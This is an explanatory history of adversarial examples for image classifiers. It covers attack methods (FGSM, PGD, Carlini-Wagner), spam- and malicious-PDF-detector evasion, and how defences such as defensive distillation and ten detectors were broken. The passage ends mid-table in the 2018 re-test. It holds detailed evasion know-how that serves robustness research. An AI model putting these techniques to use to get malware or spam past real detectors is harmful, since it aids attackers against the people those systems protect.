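# Adversarial examples since 2013 and the long search for a fix

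## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, even though the right answer has not changed. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories such as "cat" or "ship". Models' vulnerability to such inputs became widely known in late 2013, and researchers have been trying to fix it since.

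Image classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples in 2026. The best model on RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, correctly labels 93.68% of ordinary test pictures but only 73.71% once an attacker has altered them. A network trained in the ordinary way labels none of the altered pictures correctly.

### From training to attack

A digital picture is a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten categories, measure 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value, so one picture is 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. An image classifier is a formula that turns those numbers into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. The formula's adjustable constants are called weights. WideResNet-70-16, a network design often used in this field, has 267 million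 of them.

Training sets the model's weights. For each training picture, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. The usual loss function converts the model's scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct category. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many pictures.

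The same calculation can be applied to the picture, because the loss depends on the pixels as well as the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the efficient procedure used to train the network, also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. An attacker therefore keeps the weights fixed and slightly changes the 3,072 pixel values in whatever direction raises the loss. Chan (2020), in lecture slides, describes training as a search for good weights and an attack as a search for a "nasty" input.

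The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the version that most current work uses. The attack starts by making a small random change to the picture. It then computes the gradient for every pixel value, keeps only the sign, and moves each value a fixed step in that direction (2/255 of the brightness range in the team's training runs). If a value is now further from the original than allowed, the attack moves it back to the limit. It then repeats the process from the gradient calculation, typically for ten rounds during training. The team used forty rounds for testing.

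### The perturbation budget

"Slightly" needs a number. Write x for the original picture, y for its correct category, f(x) for the model's answer and δ for the list of changes, one per pixel value. An adversarial example is then a picture x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the whole change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, uses essentially this definition. It explicitly assumes that a small enough change leaves the true category the same. Many papers also require that the model classified the original correctly, so that the change turns a right answer into a wrong one. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as a stop sign read as a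 speed limit, and any other error counts as failure.

Researchers mostly use two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The standard CIFAR-10 test uses the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255. Researchers rescale brightness from 0–255 to 0–1, so 8/255 means eight steps on the original scale, about 3% of the range. A pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each either up or down.

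If every value moves the full eight steps, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74. RobustBench also has an ℓ2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5. Within that budget, an attacker could shift every value by a little over two steps, or shift a single value by 127. The two norms allow quite different changes to an image, so a robustness score means little unless the norm and budget are reported with it.

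A change of 8/255 is often visible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people bird photographs, some of them altered, after warning them what to look for. Participants spotted the alteration more than 80% of the time at 8/255 but almost always missed it at 1/255. Ordinary networks fail even at the smaller size. On the same collection of bird photographs, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 fell from 73.72% accuracy to 0.15% at 1/255. Accuracy falls slightly more gradually on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary WideResNet dropped from 93.55% to 37.51% at 1/255, 5.62% at 2/255 and 0.03% at 4/255. The 8/255 limit is meant to preserve the correct label, and a person who notices speckle on a photograph of a heron can still see that it is a heron.

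### What the attacker may know and do

The norm and the budget are parts of a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is not scientific, because it is either impossible or trivial to refute. It is trivial to refute if the attacker has no limits, since they could replace a picture of a cat with one of a ship, or tamper with the model's weights.

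Researchers usually assume that the attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's design and weights. Under black-box access, the attacker can at most send in pictures and look at the answers. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

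A defence may draw fresh random numbers for every picture and keep them secret, as an encryption system does with its key, provided the attacker knows how the numbers are generated. The attacker can respond by averaging over many draws. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a randomised defence, reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against an attack that averages over 20 draws. This averaging is a simple case of an adaptive attack, one that its designer builds against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Tests without adaptive attacks can be badly misleading. Some defences only scramble the gradients, which researchers call gradient masking, so gradient-based attacks fail to find adversarial examples that still exist.

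Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks are only a small part of what a real adversary might try. Someone trying to get malware past a detector, for example, doesn't care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its damage. The researchers defend studying the narrow problem because it is well defined and because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

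### Three kinds of accuracy, and two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which no change within the budget alters the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. The two measures are equal when the budget is zero, and robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows.

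It is hard to show that no permitted change fools a classifier, because there are too many changes to test. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has 17 possible settings (fewer if the value is close to pure black or white), which gives roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted pictures. Testing some at random is almost useless. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. Researchers therefore use attacks, which are directed searches for failures.

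If an attack finds an altered picture that changes the model's answer, the model is not robust on the original. If the attack finds nothing, either no such picture exists or the attack was too weak to find it. Accuracy under known attacks is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it counts every picture on which the model is robust plus an unknown number for which an adversarial example exists but the attacks failed to find one. A better attack can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged.

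MeanSparse, a RobustBench entry, adds an operation to an already robust network. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the field's standard test, and 73.10% under a stronger attack that takes the added operation into account. The RobustBench leaderboard uses the lower figure and ranks the model second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, uses only AutoAttack and ranks it first.

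Certified accuracy comes at the same quantity from below. Here a mathematical argument, computed for each test picture, proves that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer, and only pictures with both a proof and a correct answer count. Pictures without a proof may still be robust; the method just couldn't show it. Putting the pieces in order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

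The gap between a network's accuracy under attack and its proven robust accuracy is usually wide, but it is only 0.4 percentage points for one small five-layer network on RobustBench. The network's proven accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so on a test set of 10,000 pictures, the number it classifies robustly is known to within 40. The tradeoff is a low clean accuracy of 44.73%.

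A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but as Brau and colleagues stress, a stable answer can be confidently wrong. The certificate also applies only to the picture for which it was computed, so it doesn't cover pictures the camera takes later. A network without a certificate isn't necessarily weak, because it can be hard to attack even when there is no practical way to prove it.

### What "solved" could mean

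Carlini and colleagues list three reasons for studying adversarial examples, and each suggests a different test of when the problem is solved. The reasons are to guarantee behaviour in the worst case, to measure progress towards human abilities, and to stop real attackers.

The parity standard requires robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy of a good ordinary model. Comparing a model only with its own clean accuracy isn't enough, because a program that answers "cat" to everything scores 10% on CIFAR-10 with or without an attack. Bunzel puts the best ordinary CIFAR-10 result at 99.5%, and none of the 186 robust models in the comparison, across four tests, matches the best ordinary model on clean pictures. To reach parity, they would have to close that gap as well as the one between their own clean and robust accuracy.

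Under the human-level standard, a model must do as well on attacked pictures as a person does. To estimate human accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which their best model failed under attack. Average human accuracy came to 90.46%, assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right. The team judged that 727 of the attacked pictures no longer showed the labelled object clearly, or showed something else, which explains some of the human errors. The assumption that a change of 8/255 preserves the label thus fails on about 7% of the test set, at least when the attack targets a very robust model. To score 100% on that set, a model would have to agree with labels that are no longer true. These pictures also lower the human accuracy that a model has to match.

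The 90% figure is uncertain. All three viewers belonged to the research team, and the attack targeted the network, not them. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, and Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that targeting an individual observer is hard to do experimentally, so people may have weak spots of their own that no one has found. The human score is therefore also only an upper bound, in the sense used above.

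Training for robustness constrains a model only on pictures very close to natural ones, so a model that matched human accuracy within the perturbation budget would not necessarily see as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, without keeping them close to any photograph, and had 60 people sort them. Two people agreed on the same picture 81.3% of the time on average, while 17 other robust models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time.

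The fit-for-use standard is whether a model is robust enough for a particular job, which depends on how often attacks come and how much harm they do. Carlini and colleagues observe that where attacks are rare and their consequences mild, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. Suppose the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% of clean pictures right and no attacked ones, while the leader on RobustBench gets 93.68% of clean pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones right. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when attackers have tampered with more than about 7% of the pictures. If an error on an attacked picture is ten times as harmful as any other, the threshold drops below 1%.

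## 2004 to 2014: the discovery and the first explanation

### Spam filters

Spammers altered their messages to fool classifiers long before anyone did the same to photographs. Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in spam than in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. Words typical of ordinary mail have negative weights, so a spammer can add a few of them to lower the total without changing the sales pitch.

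The difficulty is knowing which words to add. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, presented two attacks on it at a conference at MIT in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that the first attack, which added random words, got only 0.04% of messages through. The second sent 10,000 padded messages to one user, each with a hidden remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived. A second filter, trained on those results, identified a small set of words that could get spam past the user's filter. Turning off remote images was enough to stop this attack.

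Later that year, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) analysed the contest as a game between a filter and a spammer. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each message, the filter missed all of them. A filter that predicted and allowed for the spammer's changes to each message missed only 93, but the researchers had given it the spammer's costs and it assumed the right strategy. When both sides kept adapting, the game never settled. Words that got spam through in one round counted as signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and after that they worked again.

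In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) tested two types of filter trained on about half a million Hotmail messages. Adding 150 words or fewer got half the blocked spam through, and 30 words were enough if the spammer could send test messages to the filter. Retraining the filter often helped a good deal. Graham-Cumming reviewed this work in 2006 and judged the attacks real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

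### Attacks by gradient

A naive Bayes score is a sum, so an attacker who knows the weights can pick the best words from a list. Many researchers hoped that classifiers with more complicated formulas would be harder to fool. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) tested this on small neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two categories by the widest possible margin. Their attack was already close to PGD, except that its steps lowered the score for the correct category instead of raising the loss.

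The team first tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. A linear SVM trained to distinguish 3s from 7s soon misclassified an altered 3 as a 7, although the image hardly resembled a 7. The total change was limited to the equivalent of turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white.

The more practical target was a malicious-PDF detector that counted keywords in each file's structure. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear SVM set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files. The attack worked almost as well when it was built on a substitute detector, trained on 100 files labeled with the real detector's answers.

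The neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Their scores were nearly flat across large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps. Many more attacks succeeded once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless files. The uninformative gradient was an early case of what researchers later called gradient masking.

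### Deep networks fail on invisible changes

By 2013, deep networks, which stack many layers of computation, had become the best image classifiers. That December, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small to see could make these networks misclassify an image. The team, mostly at Google and New York University, named such altered images "adversarial examples". They tested several small networks on MNIST, the well-known network AlexNet on a large photograph collection called ImageNet, and a very large network trained on about 10 million images from YouTube videos.

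Their attack looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer t. Solving that directly is hard, so they solved an easier problem. In the form that Carlini and Wagner (2016) give in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, it is to

minimise c·‖δ‖² + loss(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The first term penalises large changes, and the second penalises any answer other than t. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the attacker tries different values of c to find the smallest change that works. For each value, a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS minimises the function. It uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the function curves, which makes it accurate but slow.

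The attack succeeded on every picture the team tried. In the best-known illustration, AlexNet labels altered photographs of different things "ostrich", though a person can't tell the altered versions from the originals.

The altered pictures also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. To measure this, the team split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They then altered digits just enough to fool one network, with a typical change per pixel of about 6% of the brightness range. A network of a different design, trained on the same half, got 26.2% of these digits wrong, and one trained on the other half got 5.9% wrong. Random noise of the same size caused error rates of 2% to 3%. When the team enlarged the changes to 10% of the range, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%. An attacker can exploit this transfer between networks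 by training their own network and altering pictures to fool it, much as Biggio and colleagues had done with their substitute detector.

Nobody had a good explanation. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary pictures, and are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one. They also calculated upper limits on how much each layer could magnify a change, and found that these were large. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, was not persuaded by the limits, since an upper limit doesn't show that the magnification happens. Shalizi's slides, published in 2019 as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, suggest instead that the network is "doing exactly what it's designed to do", because even 10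 million training pictures leave enormous gaps between them and training does nothing to control the network's answers in those gaps.

### The linear explanation

A month later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a much simpler cause. Even a plain weighted sum is vulnerable if it has enough inputs, so a network can be vulnerable without having strange pockets.

Take a linear score w·x, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Changing the picture by δ changes the score by w·δ. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by moving every value the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

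δ = ε·sign(w), which raises the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the picture is, but the effect on the score grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If the average weight size is 0.01 and ε is the usual 8/255, the aligned change moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random instead, most of the effects on the score cancel out. With all weights of size 0.01, the typical shift is then ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. If the score is the log odds between two categories and the model initially gives the right one a probability of 70%, the aligned change can cut that to 47% and flip the answer, while a typical random change leaves it almost unchanged. This is why a network can tolerate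 visible noise and still fail on a change nobody notices. For a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side, with weights of the same size, the two shifts would be about 47 and 0.12.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. If the loss J is roughly linear close to a picture, then

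J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ·g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the same problem as before with g in place of w, so the best change is

δ = ε·sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient calculation per picture, while L-BFGS needs many. In the paper's famous example, a change of 0.007 per pixel value makes GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, label a panda as a gibbon.

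On MNIST, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, the method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, a deep network then among the best on this task, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A quarter of the range is a big change, but people can still read the digits easily because MNIST images are almost pure black and white.

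The success of such a crude attack supports the linear view. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved pictures steadily along the attack direction and found that the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines. Wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches, which counts against the idea of tiny pockets. This also helps explain transfer, because any change in roughly the right direction works, and networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. But a radial basis function network, which responds mainly to inputs close to stored patterns and is far from linear, still matched the maxout network's answer on 54.3% of their shared errors. The researchers accepted that linearity did not account for every transferred mistake, and others have since proposed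 further causes.

They also ruled out some easy remedies. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks still left an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group. Training on digits with random noise added left the error rate at 86% to 90%, as expected if the noise's positive and negative effects tend to cancel out.

### The first fix

The obvious remedy was to train on the altered pictures. Biggio and colleagues had suggested this in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues had tried it on a small MNIST network, getting the error rate on ordinary digits below 1.2%, but L-BFGS was too slow for them to take it much further. The fast gradient sign method produced altered pictures quickly enough to make this training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses, one for the ordinary picture and one for the altered version, and kept making new altered pictures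 as the network's weights changed.

The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network, trained for longer, averaged 0.782% over five runs, about equal to the best published result for methods that ignore the layout of the pixels. By a well-known theorem, a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function, including one that resists attack, so nothing seemed to rule out a complete fix in principle. Within a year of the discovery, researchers had a plausible cause and a treatment that took little computation, removed four-fifths of the errors on attacked digits and did not appear to reduce accuracy on ordinary ones, so it was reasonable to expect that the remaining errors would soon be eliminated too.

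The evidence was weaker than it looked, because the digits are an easy task and the researchers tested the network with the same one-step attack it had trained on. The newly trained network misclassified 19.6% of digits altered to fool the original network, compared with 17.9% of digits altered using its own gradients. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the one-step attack was evidently missing some of the network's weak spots. After the earlier experiment, Shalizi had already wondered whether such training was "just shifting around the adversarial examples". Researchers didn't train networks against the stronger, many-step PGD attack until 2017.

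### When the problem became widely recognised

The best starting date is December 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues released their paper. They presented it the following April at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and by the end of 2014 at least two other groups had begun work on models meant to resist adversarial examples. Later surveys describe the same turning point. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, write that the paper's results "triggered a wide interest of researchers". Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the "considerable attention" to 2014 and count more than 150 papers in the two years before they wrote.

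Biggio and Roli nevertheless object to treating 2014 as the start of the field. They trace it to the spam-filter work of 2004 and list a 2007 workshop at NIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and a series of security workshops that was in its tenth edition by 2017. They are right about who came first, and their complaint that later researchers kept rediscovering known results is partly fair. But specialists can know about a problem for years without the wider field noticing. In November 2014 Shalizi urged in his slides that someone try the attack on a support vector machine, more than a year after Biggio and colleagues had published such an attack. The earlier problem also looked more manageable, because spam filters could be retrained every few days and nobody had yet shown that the best image classifiers failed on changes people couldn't see.

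In the 2019 talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini starts instead with Biggio and colleagues' paper, which moves the date by only a few months. If we start in 2004, the problem would have been open for 22 years by the end of 2026 rather than 13.

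## 2015 to 2018: the first defences and how they were broken

### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, November 2015) introduced defensive distillation, which seemed to stop nearly every attack without requiring the defender to make any adversarial examples. Distillation is a method for copying what a large network has learned into a smaller one, but the defensive version copies it into another network of the same size.

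It relies on a setting in the softmax, the network's last step, which turns the scores for the categories into probabilities. Researchers call these scores logits. If zᵢ is the logit for category i, then

probability of category i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …).

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6% at a temperature of 1, but 34%, 33% and 33% at a temperature of 100.

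The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for every training picture. The defender then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels. Before using the second network, the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

The recorded probabilities hold more information than a label. A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1, and training on those numbers doesn't push the second network towards certainty. Papernot and colleagues therefore hoped its output would change only slightly when a picture was altered slightly. They also showed that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients an attacker relies on, provided the logits stay the same. They expected the network to remain insensitive to small changes after the temperature went back to 1, but said this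 needed further analysis.

They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, which several of them had helped to develop. It uses gradients to find the few pixel values that push the network most towards a chosen wrong answer, and changes them drastically, here up to a limit of 112 values. The team took 100 pictures from each collection and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong categories, for 900 attempts per network. On MNIST, 95.89% of the attempts succeeded without the defence and 0.45% succeeded with it at a temperature of 100. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. With the defence, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, which the team took as a sign that the network had become smoother.

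Papernot and colleagues conceded that other attacks might do better. But they also wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race". They argued that existing attacks were roughly optimal against any model and that it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of the distillation. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

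### An error hidden by a flat surface

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained where the tiny gradients came from. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, and the network compensates by making them about 100 times larger. The argument for smaller gradients had assumed that the logits stay fixed. On MNIST the sizes of a picture's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. Once the temperature is back at 1, the logits are no longer divided, so the winning category gets a probability of almost exactly 1 and the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

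A made-up example shows why this stops an attack without removing the error. Suppose that an attacker changes a picture in one particular direction, by up to eight brightness steps, and that the network has only two categories. In an ordinary network, the correct category's logit starts 5 above the other one and loses 1 per step, so the answer flips after five steps. Distillation at a temperature of 100 multiplies both numbers by 100. The lead starts at 500 and shrinks by 100 per step, so the answer flips at the same place. The loss looks very different, though:

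| Steps from the original | Loss, ordinary network | Loss, distilled network | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0 | right |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0 | right |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0 | right |
| 6 | 1.313 | 100 | wrong |

The zeros come from rounding. The true loss at the start is about 10⁻²¹⁷, and the 32-bit numbers these programs use can't represent anything positive below about 10⁻⁴⁵. On the ordinary network, PGD with a step size of two increases the loss and reaches the wrong answer on its third step. On the distilled network, the computed gradient at the start is zero, so the attack never moves, although a misclassified input is just as close.

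An attacker who knows about the distillation can divide the logits by 100 before the softmax to restore the ordinary network's losses. With that change and two smaller ones to JSMA, Carlini and Wagner got a network distilled at a temperature of 100 to give the chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing about 36 pixels each time. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. They warned that this comparison was a little unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but the results showed no sign that distillation helped.

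### The Carlini and Wagner attack

A repaired version of one old attack left open how the defence would do against a better one. In August 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced the general method that researchers now call the Carlini and Wagner attack. Like the L-BFGS attack of 2013, it looks for a small change δ that produces a chosen wrong answer t, but it replaces the loss with a function of the logits. In its ℓ2 form, the problem is to

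minimise ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ),

where f(x′) = max( [largest logit other than t's] − [logit of t], −κ ).

The bracketed difference is the amount by which the target category trails its strongest rival, and it reaches zero when the two are level. With κ at zero the attack goes no further, while a larger κ makes it continue until the target leads by κ, which gives a more confident mistake. In the example above, the difference starts at 500 and drops by 100 with every step, so the surface is never flat.

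Carlini and Wagner chose this function after comparing seven candidates. The choice mattered even against an undefended MNIST network, where three of the seven failed on at least a quarter of randomly chosen targets. Functions based on probabilities make it hard to choose the constant c. In one case the gradient was about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original picture. A value of c large enough to start the search was then far too large later on, and the search ended with needlessly big changes. Logits vary much less, so one value can work throughout, and the attack finds it by repeatedly halving the range. To keep each pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the attack writes it as ½(tanh w + 1) and adjusts w freely.

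Against networks distilled at a temperature of 100, the attack succeeded on every picture tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, as did its versions for the ℓ∞ norm and for the number of changed pixels. The average ℓ2 length of the change needed to reach a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe this as almost no added value. That seems slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but the gain is far smaller than a fall in attack success to 5%. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success again dropped quickly as the temperature rose, while the distance that the new attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

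Some of distillation's inventors, including Papernot and McDaniel, helped find another way round it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Many pictures altered to fool an undefended substitute network also fooled the distilled one, an effect known as transfer. The team named the general fault gradient masking. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more broadly that transfer should work against any defence that hides the gradients without correcting the wrong answers. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it works against distillation by raising κ. At a κ of 40, nearly all the digits that fooled an ordinary network also fooled a distilled one, though a κ of 20 was enough between two ordinary networks.

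Dividing the logits by the temperature made the other attacks work against defensive distillation, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why. In May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could now evade the defence, and attributed this to gradient masking. They proposed a revised version, which they had tested only on MNIST and called preliminary.

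### Ten ways to detect an altered picture

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) acknowledged in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that nobody yet had a completely effective defence. By then many researchers were trying to detect altered pictures, which looked easier than classifying them correctly. A detector only has to notice the alteration, so that the system can refuse to answer.

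In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. The designers of seven detectors had not released their code, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those. They simulated three attackers: one who didn't know a detector was there, one who knew its type but not its weights, and one who knew everything about it.

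Six of the detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the attacker who knew nothing about them. The designers had mostly tested them on pictures from weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, and the Carlini and Wagner attack leaves different traces. One detector, a small network that read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the pictures from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. The first stage of another detector, which looked for odd statistics in the inner layers, was close to useless on MNIST. It caught 62% of the altered digits but also flagged 37% of the ordinary ones.

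Two more detectors used a network trained to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones. On MNIST, they caught about 98% of the altered digits. An attacker can get past such a detector by merging it with the classifier into a single function that has one extra category, "altered", which gets the highest score whenever the detector would flag the picture. A normal targeted attack on the merged function then finds a picture for which the chosen wrong answer scores highest, so the detector doesn't flag it. This worked every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before (2.26 and 2.31, compared with 2.05). The same method also beat the detector that read the inner layers, with changes that were 34% larger but still invisible.

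Other designers tried to detect altered images from their statistics. Principal component analysis describes each picture as a mixture of patterns, ranked from most to least variable across a collection. Altered MNIST digits contained far more of the lowest-ranked patterns than unaltered ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border is almost always completely black, and the attacks had lightened it a little. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border. A related proposal fed the classifier only the 25 highest-ranked patterns. This made a simple network nearly three times as hard to fool, but an undefended convolutional network, the standard design for images, was harder still to fool.

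A test that compares whole sets of pictures failed to distinguish 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 pictures from natural ones. Kernel density estimation, which checks whether the network's inner response to a picture resembles its responses to training pictures of the same category, did fairly well on MNIST, where it forced the attacker to make changes of 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. It failed on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the time the altered picture looked more typical of its new category than the original did of its own. Blurring the picture before classifying it didn't help either. A blur is a fixed weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, so it acts as one more layer of the network, and the attacker can compute gradients through it.

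The most successful method used dropout, which switches off some of the network's units at random. The detector runs the same picture through the network 30 times and flags it if the outputs disagree too much. It caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures when the attacker didn't know about it. The extra-category attack failed too, with the detector still catching 60%. Carlini and Wagner traced this failure to a familiar problem. The measure of disagreement used probabilities, so no single value of c suited the whole search. They then looked for pictures that fooled many randomly thinned networks at once. Such a picture gets the same wrong answer on nearly every run, so the detector finds little disagreement. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as long, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences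 that they had not completely broken.

These results undermined the idea behind detection as well as the ten detectors. The designers had assumed that adversarial examples differ from natural images in some way that an attacker can't avoid. Every difference Carlini and Wagner examined depended on a particular attack or dataset.

### The re-test of 2018

Many designers responded by testing against stronger, many-step attacks, and some new defences appeared to survive them. ICLR's 2018 conference accepted nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. In February, before the conference met, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, each within the threat model its designers had chosen.

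| Defence | Test pictures | What it did | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Flagged pictures whose distances to their neighbours looked unusual | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Cropped, compressed or rebuilt the picture | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Switched off units at random | 0% |
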